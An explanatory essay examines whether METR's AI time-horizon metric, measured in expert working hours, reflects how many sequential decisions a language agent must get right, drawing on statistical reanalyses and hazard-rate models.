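# Does task length in human working time measure how many decisions a language agent faces?

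## What is a time horizon, and how does it differ from a count of decisions?

A language agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command on a computer, and reading the result. Researchers often rate such agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the agent should complete with a given probability, 50% unless stated otherwise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for the best model of early 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models had reached about a human work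 week by November 2026.

Measuring tasks in human working time is appealing largely because hours are easy to grasp. But an agent works in steps, and the size of a step varies from one system to another. An agent may need only one short program to do a job that takes a person a day of typing, yet face several choices in a row, each depending on the one before, in a job that a person finishes in minutes. Decision depth is the number of consequential choices an agent must get right, one after another, to finish a task. It is an open question whether tasks that take people many hours also have great decision depth.

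### How much one step can hold

An agent has two parts, the model and the software around it, which researchers call a scaffold or harness. In the simplest scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used, an agent step is one cycle in which the model writes a command and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The steps repeat until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

An agent can do a lot of thinking within one step. OpenAI's o1 model handled tools poorly in the simple loop, so METR used a scaffold in which the model wrote a plan, proposed six commands, and scored each one twice. The scaffold then ran only the command with the best average score. This whole process counts as one step because only one command reached the computer. In episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, METR researcher David Rein estimated that agents take roughly 10 to 50 actions on METR's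 longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning behind each.

Steps also differ in how much they do. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, each action may be a single click or keystroke. An agent with a command line can move a thousand files in one action, or write a whole program and run it. Even with the same tools, some models do more per step than others. Kwa and colleagues describe runs in which GPT-4o used a separate command to write each line of a Python script to a file, on a task where o1-preview edited files efficiently. By step count, GPT-4o's version of the job is longer, though the script is the same.

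*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, published by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh in 1999, gave a formal account of coarse steps in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from reward. The paper calls the subject temporal abstraction and its basic unit an option. An option has three parts: the situations in which an agent may start it, a rule for choosing smaller actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. One example in the paper is a small grid world of four rooms joined by doorways. An agent that moves square by square needs many choices to reach another room, whereas an agent with options such as "go to that doorway" needs two or three. Single moves also count as options that stop after one move, so an agent can mix large and small steps. The number of decisions in the journey therefore depends on which options the agent has. A program that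 a language agent writes resembles an option, because the agent decides nothing more until the program stops. But an option's rule covers every situation that may arise while it runs, whereas a program copes only with the situations its author thought of.

### How METR measures the horizon

In 2023, Richard Ngo suggested rating general AI by the length of time over which it outperforms most human experts, and METR turned a version of that idea into a measurement. The procedure begins with tasks that a computer can score, and the 2025 study used 170 of them. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a suite of tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The remaining 66 were "software atomic actions" of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the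 file most likely to contain a password.

People with the relevant expertise then do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so if one needs an hour and the other needs four, the task length is two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average. A few people finish very slowly, and the geometric mean keeps their times from dominating. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves. For the RE-Bench problems, they instead fixed the time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. The enlarged suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January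 had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Agents attempt the same tasks with the same tools. In the 2025 study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR now uses six runs per task. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it sets a success threshold that represents human performance.

The last stage is a curve. For each agent, METR fits the formula

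p = σ(β(log h − log t))

in which

- p is the probability that the agent completes the task;
- t is the human time of the task, which METR already has from the timings;
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon;
- β is the steepness with which success falls away as tasks get longer;
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The fit finds the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that twenty crossword puzzles do not dominate the estimate. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

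The formula is easier to read as odds. With natural logarithms, it rearranges to p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has odds of four to one on a half-hour task, a success rate of 80%, and odds of one to four on an eight-hour task, a success rate of 20%. A β of about 1 is realistic for the models of 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length, in human time, at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

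This fit assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, an assumption that Fithian (2026) relaxes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It also takes difficulty from the human timings alone. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, estimates how hard each question is from who gets it right. METR used the same form of model but replaced the estimated difficulty with log t, which allows the result to be expressed in hours. The equation therefore does not include steps, choices or mistakes, so two tasks with the same human time get the same predicted success rate, however differently an agent has to go about them.

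A model can have a 50% horizon at a given task length without having a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. METR's explanatory page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than human time separates the tasks it always solves from those it never solves.

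### Whose hours they are

The hours in a time horizon are the hours a person would need for a task, not the agent's running time. According to METR, when an agent completes a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, largely because it takes fewer actions. It often writes code in one go where a person would build it piece by piece, and it needs to look up less. The time horizon is also not how long someone can leave an agent alone, because the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or spend all night on one that it never solves. Confusion on these points is common. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that describes METR's plot as often misinterpreted.

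How long a person can leave an agent alone bears on its autonomy, which is how much it does, and with what consequences, without a person directing, checking or correcting it. A long time horizon may well go with more autonomy, but the measurement doesn't record whether anyone was supervising the agent.

### From hours to decisions

METR's own reasons for using human time give readers some basis for treating it as a count of decisions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that agents seem to struggle with stringing together long sequences of actions more than they lack the skill for single steps. If so, a measure of length should capture what they find hard. On AXRP, Rein said that one intuition behind the measure is the number of actions a task requires, though he called that number "problematic and mushy" and hard to pin down. He expected it to correlate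 with human time but thought it harder to estimate. On this account, human time is partly a stand-in for the number of actions, chosen because it is easier to measure.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment that lead from its starting state to its completion. It treats METR's quantity as something separate, a measure of an agent's capability, and calls it "autonomy time" or "time horizon". The survey is right to separate the two, but "autonomy time" is a poor name because METR says the number is not the time an agent can act autonomously.

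Their definition still has two problems. It treats decisions, actions and interactions as though they came in equal numbers, but one interaction can contain a program that encodes thirty decisions. It also makes the horizon a property of the task and its environment, regardless of which system attempts the task, but the number of actions in a task depends on which actions are available, as the four-room grid shows. Five narrower counts avoid both problems.

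**Required steps** are the fewest agent steps that can complete a task, given the actions available. If an agent that could only press keys gains the ability to run programs, the required steps for the same task fall, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

**Realised steps** are the steps an agent took in a particular run, including detours and repeats. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, tried several times to repair the file with a text-editing command, produced faulty indentation and duplicate functions, and then rewrote the entire file. One correct edit would have been enough. A high number of realised steps can thus come from a long task or from a clumsy agent.

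**Error opportunities** are the points in a run at which the agent could make a mistake, including mistakes it could later correct. Their number can differ from the number of steps. One step can contain many error opportunities, as when the agent runs a long program, or hardly any, as when it lists the contents of a folder.

**Consequential decisions** are choices that would noticeably change the chance of success if made differently. This count is the closest to decision depth and the hardest to obtain, because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. It also requires deciding how large a change counts as noticeable.

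An **irreversible action** is one whose effect on the world nobody can undo by restoring an earlier state. Sending a payment is irreversible, but deleting a file that has a backup is not. The number of irreversible actions has no fixed relation to success, because an agent can complete a task perfectly by taking an irreversible action, or fail through mistakes that a restart would erase.

### Two tasks, six counts

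Two invented office tasks show how much these counts can differ. In the invoice task, a person takes eight hours to copy the number, date, supplier and amount from each of 400 invoices into a spreadsheet, at 72 seconds per invoice. The invoices share a layout described in the instructions, so the agent, which can write programs, needs one script to fill the spreadsheet and one check that compares a sample of rows with the originals.

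In the settings task, a shop wants to raise the limit on the payments that its live system sends to suppliers. A skilled administrator needs twenty minutes and makes six choices: which of two servers is handling the traffic, which of its settings files is in use, whether to hold outgoing payments first, what limit to enter, in what order to restart two services, and when to release the payments. Each choice depends on how the system responded to the one before, so the agent has to stop and read the result every time. (A program with a branch for every possible response could do the whole job in one step. The example assumes that the agent cannot foresee the responses.)

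| Count | Invoice task | Settings task |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 8 hours | 20 minutes |
| Required steps | 2 | 6 |
| Realised steps, in one plausible run | 5 | 9 |
| Error opportunities in that run | 8 | 9 |
| Consequential decisions | 1 | 6 |
| Irreversible actions | 0 | 1 |

In the invoice run, the agent takes five steps: it opens a sample invoice, runs its script, finds in the check that the amounts leave out tax, corrects the script and checks again. The eight error opportunities are the reading of the sample, the script's four rules (one for each field), the choice of what to check, the correction and the second check. A clerk would have had 1,600, one for each entry typed. The clerk's slips would also be scattered, whereas a wrong rule in the script spoils all 400 rows in the same way, so a small sample exposes it. None of the four rules is a consequential decision, because a mistake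 in any of them requires only one more run of the script. The consequential decision is whether to check at all. The settings run has nine steps, made up of the six choices and three extra looks at the system's status, and each step is one error opportunity. Its irreversible action is the release of the payments, since restoring the old settings would not bring the money back.

The invoice task takes a human 24 times as long as the settings task. The settings task is longer by every other count in the table, though only slightly by error opportunities. These numbers depend on the tools. An agent limited to single keystrokes would need many thousands of steps for the invoices, which would make the invoice task longer by required steps too.

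METR's formula predicts a lower success rate on the task that takes people longer. For the agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, it predicts 20% on the invoices and 86% on the settings. METR would object to the 20% figure, with good reason. On its explanatory page, METR says that a task must be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the invoices are a 72-second task done 400 times, and the formula predicts 99% success on each one. The rule brings human time closer to a count of sequential choices, because it excludes hours of work that many people could do in parallel.

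Even a coherent task, one that can't usefully be divided among many people, can take a person a long time but require few decisions from an agent. In one such task from the 2025 study, which takes people 56 minutes, the solver writes a script to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from examples. An agent that grasps the rules can submit the whole solution as a single program. On AXRP, Rein described a longer task, an attack on a modified version of MD5, which is an old algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files. The solver must find two inputs with the same fingerprint. He said this task requires more expertise than serial action. A person spends much of the time finding out which published attack applies and how to adapt it, and a model that has already learned the literature can skip part of that work.

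The settings task raises the opposite problem. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, as this one does, partly because collecting human attempts at such tasks would have been more expensive. The 86% from METR's curve is therefore an extrapolation from tasks on which an agent could usually try again.

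## How well does human time predict which tasks agents fail?

On the tasks that METR uses, human time predicts agents' failures well. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and plotted the averages against the logarithm of human time. A straight line fits the plot closely, accounting for 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83). The average success rate falls by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time.

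The very short tasks contribute a lot to that figure. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a blog post, objected that the line looks right only for tasks under a minute. A reader of the post then repeated the calculation without the 66 software atomic actions, which take people 30 seconds at most. The slope hardly changed, but R² fell to 0.51. A METR researcher replied that R² depends on the range of task lengths as well as on how strongly length and difficulty are related. If every task took 47 minutes, R² would be zero even if longer tasks were harder. The reply is sound, and the steady slope supports it. But the tasks people want to hand to agents mostly take minutes to days, and over that range human time leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

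### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They began with a version of the formula in which all the AIs share one steepness, β:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

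α is the AI's ability, and p and t are still the chance of success and the human time. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve could take many shapes but could never fall as human time rose. It converts human time into difficulty for AI, and it would be a straight line if METR's assumption held exactly.

A second version of their model gives each task its own difficulty. The expected difficulty at a given human time is f, but individual tasks, and whole families of similar tasks, can be harder or easier than that. The model estimates each task's difficulty from the AIs' successes and failures.

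The fitted curve is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour was hardly harder for the AIs than one that takes two minutes. To check that the curve was not just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted on the other four. Both of their models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the straight and curved versions are nearly the same.

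In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) had expected that letting task difficulty depart from human time would be fairly unlikely to move horizons outside their confidence intervals, but it did so for some of the AIs with horizons in the flat stretch.

The flat stretch means that equal multiples of human time are not equal gains in ability. Under METR's formula with a β of 1, an AI with a 30-minute horizon has ten times the odds of success of an AI with a 3-minute horizon on any task, and an AI with a five-hour horizon has ten times the odds again. With the curve, the ratio depends on how much difficulty rises between the two horizons. If it rises only a fifth as much between 3 and 30 minutes as the straight line implies, the ratio is 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. On a task where the weaker AI succeeds half the time, the stronger one then succeeds 61% of the time,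 rather than the 91% METR's formula predicts. The step from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same on METR's chart as the step from 30 minutes to five hours, but it takes a much smaller improvement.

If human time measured how many hard choices an agent faces, a 30-minute task should contain about 15 times as many as a two-minute task, and agents should fail it far more often. One possible explanation for why they don't is that people spend the extra minutes typing and looking things up, which models do easily. Another is that the tasks of these lengths happen to differ in other ways. The data do not show which explanation is right. Nguyen and Fithian note that where difficulty varies widely without following human time, either it is hard to predict or researchers have not yet found the right predictor.

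They also found that METR's chart tracks ability better than it tracks hours. Their estimates of each AI's ability, α, when rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons (an R² of 0.996), and did so more closely than their own corrected horizons. The correction therefore preserves the order of the models and the general pace of improvement, but changes what a particular number of minutes means. The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the data, and the work week that Faisal gave as the leading models' horizon in November 2026 is longer than that.

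### Tasks of equal length

The curve describes the average difficulty at each length, but tasks of the same length differ a great deal, and repeated runs show how much. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task would get the same result in all six independent runs only about 3% of the time, while an agent with a 99% chance would do so 94% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian used the straight-line version of the curve to calculate each AI's chance of success on each task. From those chances, they calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

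The result of an agent's first attempt at a task therefore predicts the result of its next attempt much better than the formula implies. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, which fits the same pattern.

Part of the explanation is that some tasks are harder for every AI than their length suggests. But even after Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty and each AI its own ability, runs of the same AI on the same task agreed more than chance would explain, so they had to add a separate term for the agreement. Some tasks must therefore suit particular AIs. For example, one model may have learned an obscure file format that another has never seen, and a single number for the task's difficulty can't capture that.

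Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length matters most to anyone who wants a reliable agent. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of success on half the tasks of some length and a 20% chance on the other half. It would have about a 78% chance on a task midway in difficulty, but its success rate over all the tasks is only 59%. The overall rate reaches 80% only at much shorter lengths. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues on these grounds that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, although the correction moves forecast dates by no more than about a year. METR distrusts its 80% figures for a different reason, which *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, explains. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. It can even fall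 when a model improves on long tasks, because the curve becomes less steep.

To find one source of the variation, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks that take humans equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones. In the failed runs the researchers read, agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they had not been given.

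Several of these factors concern the decisions in a task more than the amount of work. An agent that gets an error message after each mistake can try again, but one that gets no feedback has to judge for itself whether its approach is working. Human time may reflect some of this, since people slow down when they are unsure, but the messiness result shows that it does not reflect all of it. Agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks, which is somewhat reassuring about the trend, but METR's tasks are tidy compared with professional work. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 out of 16 for messiness.

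### One fix, two lengths

Human time also depends on who does the work. METR compared how long different people took to make a small set of changes to its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

The maintainers and contractors had to make the same changes. If a fix takes a maintainer ten minutes and a contractor two hours, METR's formula gives an agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 an 86% chance of success based on the maintainer's time and 33% based on the contractor's. The contractors presumably spent most of the extra time learning how the code worked, which the maintainers already knew. An agent that has never seen the code has to learn it too, so the contractor is the fairer comparison. METR's main timings likewise come from people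 who know the field but have no prior knowledge of the particular task.

Human time could still track the number of decisions given this result, but only if the person being timed starts out knowing about as much as the agent does. A contractor may well face more decisions than a maintainer on the way to the same fix, because finding the right file in unfamiliar code involves choices that the maintainer no longer has to make. If the agent has good notes on the code, the contractor's time is the wrong measure, even though the fix is the same. The two times also don't show how much of the contractor's extra work was making choices and how much was just reading.

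Whose working time is used may also affect the measured speed of progress. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of fixes to public software projects, and its time estimates assume an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suggest that the estimates may underestimate how long contractors would take, especially on the easier fixes. If so, the estimates exaggerate the relative gap in human time between easy and hard fixes, and the same improvement in an agent multiplies its measured horizon by more.

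### How much errors in the timings matter

Experts estimated the human time for 29% of the tasks in METR's larger suite, because METR had no usable timings for them. Such estimates can be wrong. One person who wrote a task for METR complained in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version.

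*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much such errors affect METR's results. METR treats each human time as exact, whereas the reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts at each task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no one completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

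A constant error in METR's estimates of human time would not change the doubling time. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every published horizon is too short by the same factor, and horizons still double at the same rate. A model with a published horizon of two hours could have a true horizon of 4.6 hours, or of 52 minutes if the error ran the other way, and the trend would be the same.

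Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person longer than six hours, but METR averages only the successful times. METR defended this in its January note, saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Both points have merit, but the data published so far don't show how many failures had little to do with the task.

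An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025. Kwa argues in the January note that even an error of this kind would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

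The small number of tasks is as serious a problem as the timings when estimating a single model's horizon. shash42 pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its published horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled down the whole curve. There were only about six of these longer tasks, and most were cybersecurity contests, which shash42 suspects Anthropic, the model's developer, had avoided training it on. If so, the 59-minute horizon partly reflects a gap in one subject.

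METR's researchers largely accept this criticism. Their January note gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and they insist that readers take the interval seriously. METR's larger suite lowered the top of that interval from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

They do not accept another of shash42's objections, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. shash42 had supported this objection by recovering the trend from each model's overall score alone, without knowing which tasks it had solved. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied by fitting a quite different curve, which also produced exponential growth. This employee thinks the trend arises mainly because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a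 logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores on them rise at a steady rate. Longer tasks are also harder for models, consistently enough for one number to summarise a model's performance.

That answers the objection about the curve, but it also shows how much the hours depend on the human times. The agents' scores rise steadily, and the human times convert those scores into hours that grow exponentially. The conversion is meaningful only to the extent that human time tracks difficulty.

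Another part of the criticism still stands, which is that a model's time horizon can grow without the model getting better at other tasks that take humans just as long. This can happen because METR has published descriptions of its tasks and AI companies train heavily on the same kinds of work. Kwa concedes in the January note that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, which makes it hard to build a test that does not overstate performance on real work.

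### Other kinds of work

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that hours probably can't put every kind of difficulty on one scale. Tasks can be hard because they need physical effort, a great deal of calculation, skill with people or a new scientific idea. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essay adds that METR uses only tasks with precise criteria that a computer can check. AI companies can train their models most easily on such tasks, so they probably make AI look more capable than it is.

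In the comments below the essay, one reader compared the time horizon to the scaling laws of machine learning, which describe how a model's errors fall as it grows. Those laws were useful before anyone could explain them, and a steady trend in horizons might be too. One of the METR paper's authors also defended its checks on more realistic work, including the messiness scores and the fixes to METR's own code. Another participant replied that these checks still involve software tasks with checkable answers, so they barely address the objection. That seems right about the level of ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements with new tasks, including more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

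In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* had already applied METR's method to other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks and estimates of how long their tasks take people. Leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. On OSWorld, one such computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures that its creators examined. Physical tasks can be even harder, and Kwa's January note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

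Agents' success rates on tasks that take a person an hour differ widely between domains. An agent that can write an hour's worth of code may fail at two minutes of clicking through menus. A person who finds both jobs easy has no reason to expect this, because aiming a mouse pointer does not feel like a separate skill. Time horizons for computer use doubled about as fast as those for software, even though the success rates differed. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling around every 20 months.

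Within a single domain, the link between human time and agent failure can be strong or almost absent. METR measured its strength by how much the odds of failure rise when human time doubles. On METR's own tasks, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8. METR decided that a time horizon means little on benchmarks where the factor is below 1.28 for most models, and it left those benchmarks out of its main comparison.

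Human time was strongly linked to failure on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but METR suspects that the harder problems there differ in more than length. If so, human time predicts failure on these problems because it correlates with whatever else makes them hard. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the failures of the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the link can disappear as models improve, though the sample was small.

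According to Nguyen and Fithian, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026) found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The study used thousands of evaluations by workers and covered far more kinds of work than METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks may still differ in difficulty along a single scale, even when human time is a poor measure of it.

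Price was no better a predictor on SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 real freelance software jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant correlation with price. The result surprised METR because the jobs require much the same skills as its own tasks, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still could not explain it. Longer jobs would be expected to pay more, but the result is only indirect evidence against human time because nobody timed the work.

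Video length was also a poor predictor. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. The videos might have contained long stretches irrelevant to the question, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant. Each doubling of the relevant length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

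Video length also differs from human time, because a person can skip through an hour of video in a few minutes. METR suspects that the link is weak because a question about a video needs roughly the same number of basic steps however long the video is, and this explanation applies to other tasks too. A commenter on shash42's post similarly pointed out that a person multiplying by hand needs more time for each extra digit, whereas a calculator handles every multiplication equally well until the answer has too many digits for it. Where human time does predict failure, METR suggests that longer tasks may contain more steps and that an agent may have to succeed at all of them.

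## Do agents fail longer tasks because there are more steps to get wrong?

If an agent has to get every step of a task right, its success rate should fall predictably as tasks get longer. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford worked out what that decline should look like in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and compared the result with METR's data.

Suppose that a task consists of equal subtasks, each of which takes a person m minutes, and that the agent completes each one with probability q, whatever happened on the others. A task of t minutes contains t/m subtasks, so the chance of completing them all is

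S(t) = q^(t/m)

The 50% horizon, h, is the length at which this chance is one half, so q^(h/m) = 1/2. Raising both sides to the power t/h gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the horizon is the half-life. The hazard rate, the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length given no failure so far, stays constant throughout the task. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, it is about 0.58% per minute of human time.

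Doubling a task's length therefore squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If a constant hazard explains the failures, a task that takes people twice as long has twice as many places where the agent can fail for good, so hours are a good guide to relative decision depth. But the formula can't be used to work out the number of such places. Ord points out that it gives the same answer whether one treats an hour's work as a single task, as six tasks of ten minutes, or as one task of 20 minutes and forty of one minute.

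### Checking the 80% horizon

The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, since 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8 when t/h = 0.32. The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found in METR's results is a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, Ord judged the ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data were. That was reasonable for one model, but the other models' ratios are also below 0.32.

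However, the ratio adds no information beyond the steepness β, because METR calculates the 80% horizon from the fitted curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β). A ratio of 0.32 would need a β of about 1.2, and anything that flattens the curve makes the ratio smaller.

METR has found two things that lower the ratio of a model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon. One is occasional failure on very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so fitting them makes the curve less steep. When METR counted every run by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The other is error in the human task times. METR's rough correction for this error raised the same model's ratio from about a tenth to about a sixth. Neither change raises the ratio to the third that Ord predicted,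 but both show that the gap between his prediction and METR's figure is partly due to measurement.

In *BRIDGE* (2026), the leading models had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes and a 50% horizon of about two hours, a ratio much closer to Ord's. But *BRIDGE* estimates how long tasks take people from how well models do on them. A task that is unusually hard for models therefore gets a longer time estimate, which removes some of the variation that flattens METR's curve.

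Even a close fit would be weak evidence that tasks are chains of steps. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted an exponential curve like Ord's to AI results on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. They sorted the problems into six groups by human solving time and compared the curve with each group's average success rate. The median R² across 22 AI configurations was 0.92. Yet solving a Project Euler problem typically depends on finding one mathematical shortcut, after which there is little left to get wrong. Holmes and Schmitt call the fit "encouraging but not decisive" for the idea that tasks are chains. It seems more like a warning against inferring a chain from the curve, since the curve fits well on problems that are mostly not chains.

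### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the hazard rate change during a task. It is the Weibull curve, the next simplest in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

Here λ sets the overall level of the hazard, and k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1.

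The two horizons together determine k. At the 50% horizon, (λt)^k must equal −ln 0.5, or 0.693. At the 80% horizon, it must equal −ln 0.8, or 0.223. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

(80% horizon / 50% horizon)^k = 0.322

If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, then 0.2^k = 0.322, and k is about 0.70. Kwa and colleagues reported that it was four to six times shorter, which gives a k between 0.82 and 0.63. Hamilton's fits gave a k of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks.

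Ord changed his mind as a result. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

Taken literally, a k of 0.7 means that the hazard rate drops by about 19% each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. If every consequential decision carried the same risk, a task ten times as long would contain only about five times as many of them, so hours would overstate the number of decisions in long tasks. A plausible explanation for the falling hazard rate is that an agent makes its riskiest choices early, when it settles on an approach, and the rest is routine.

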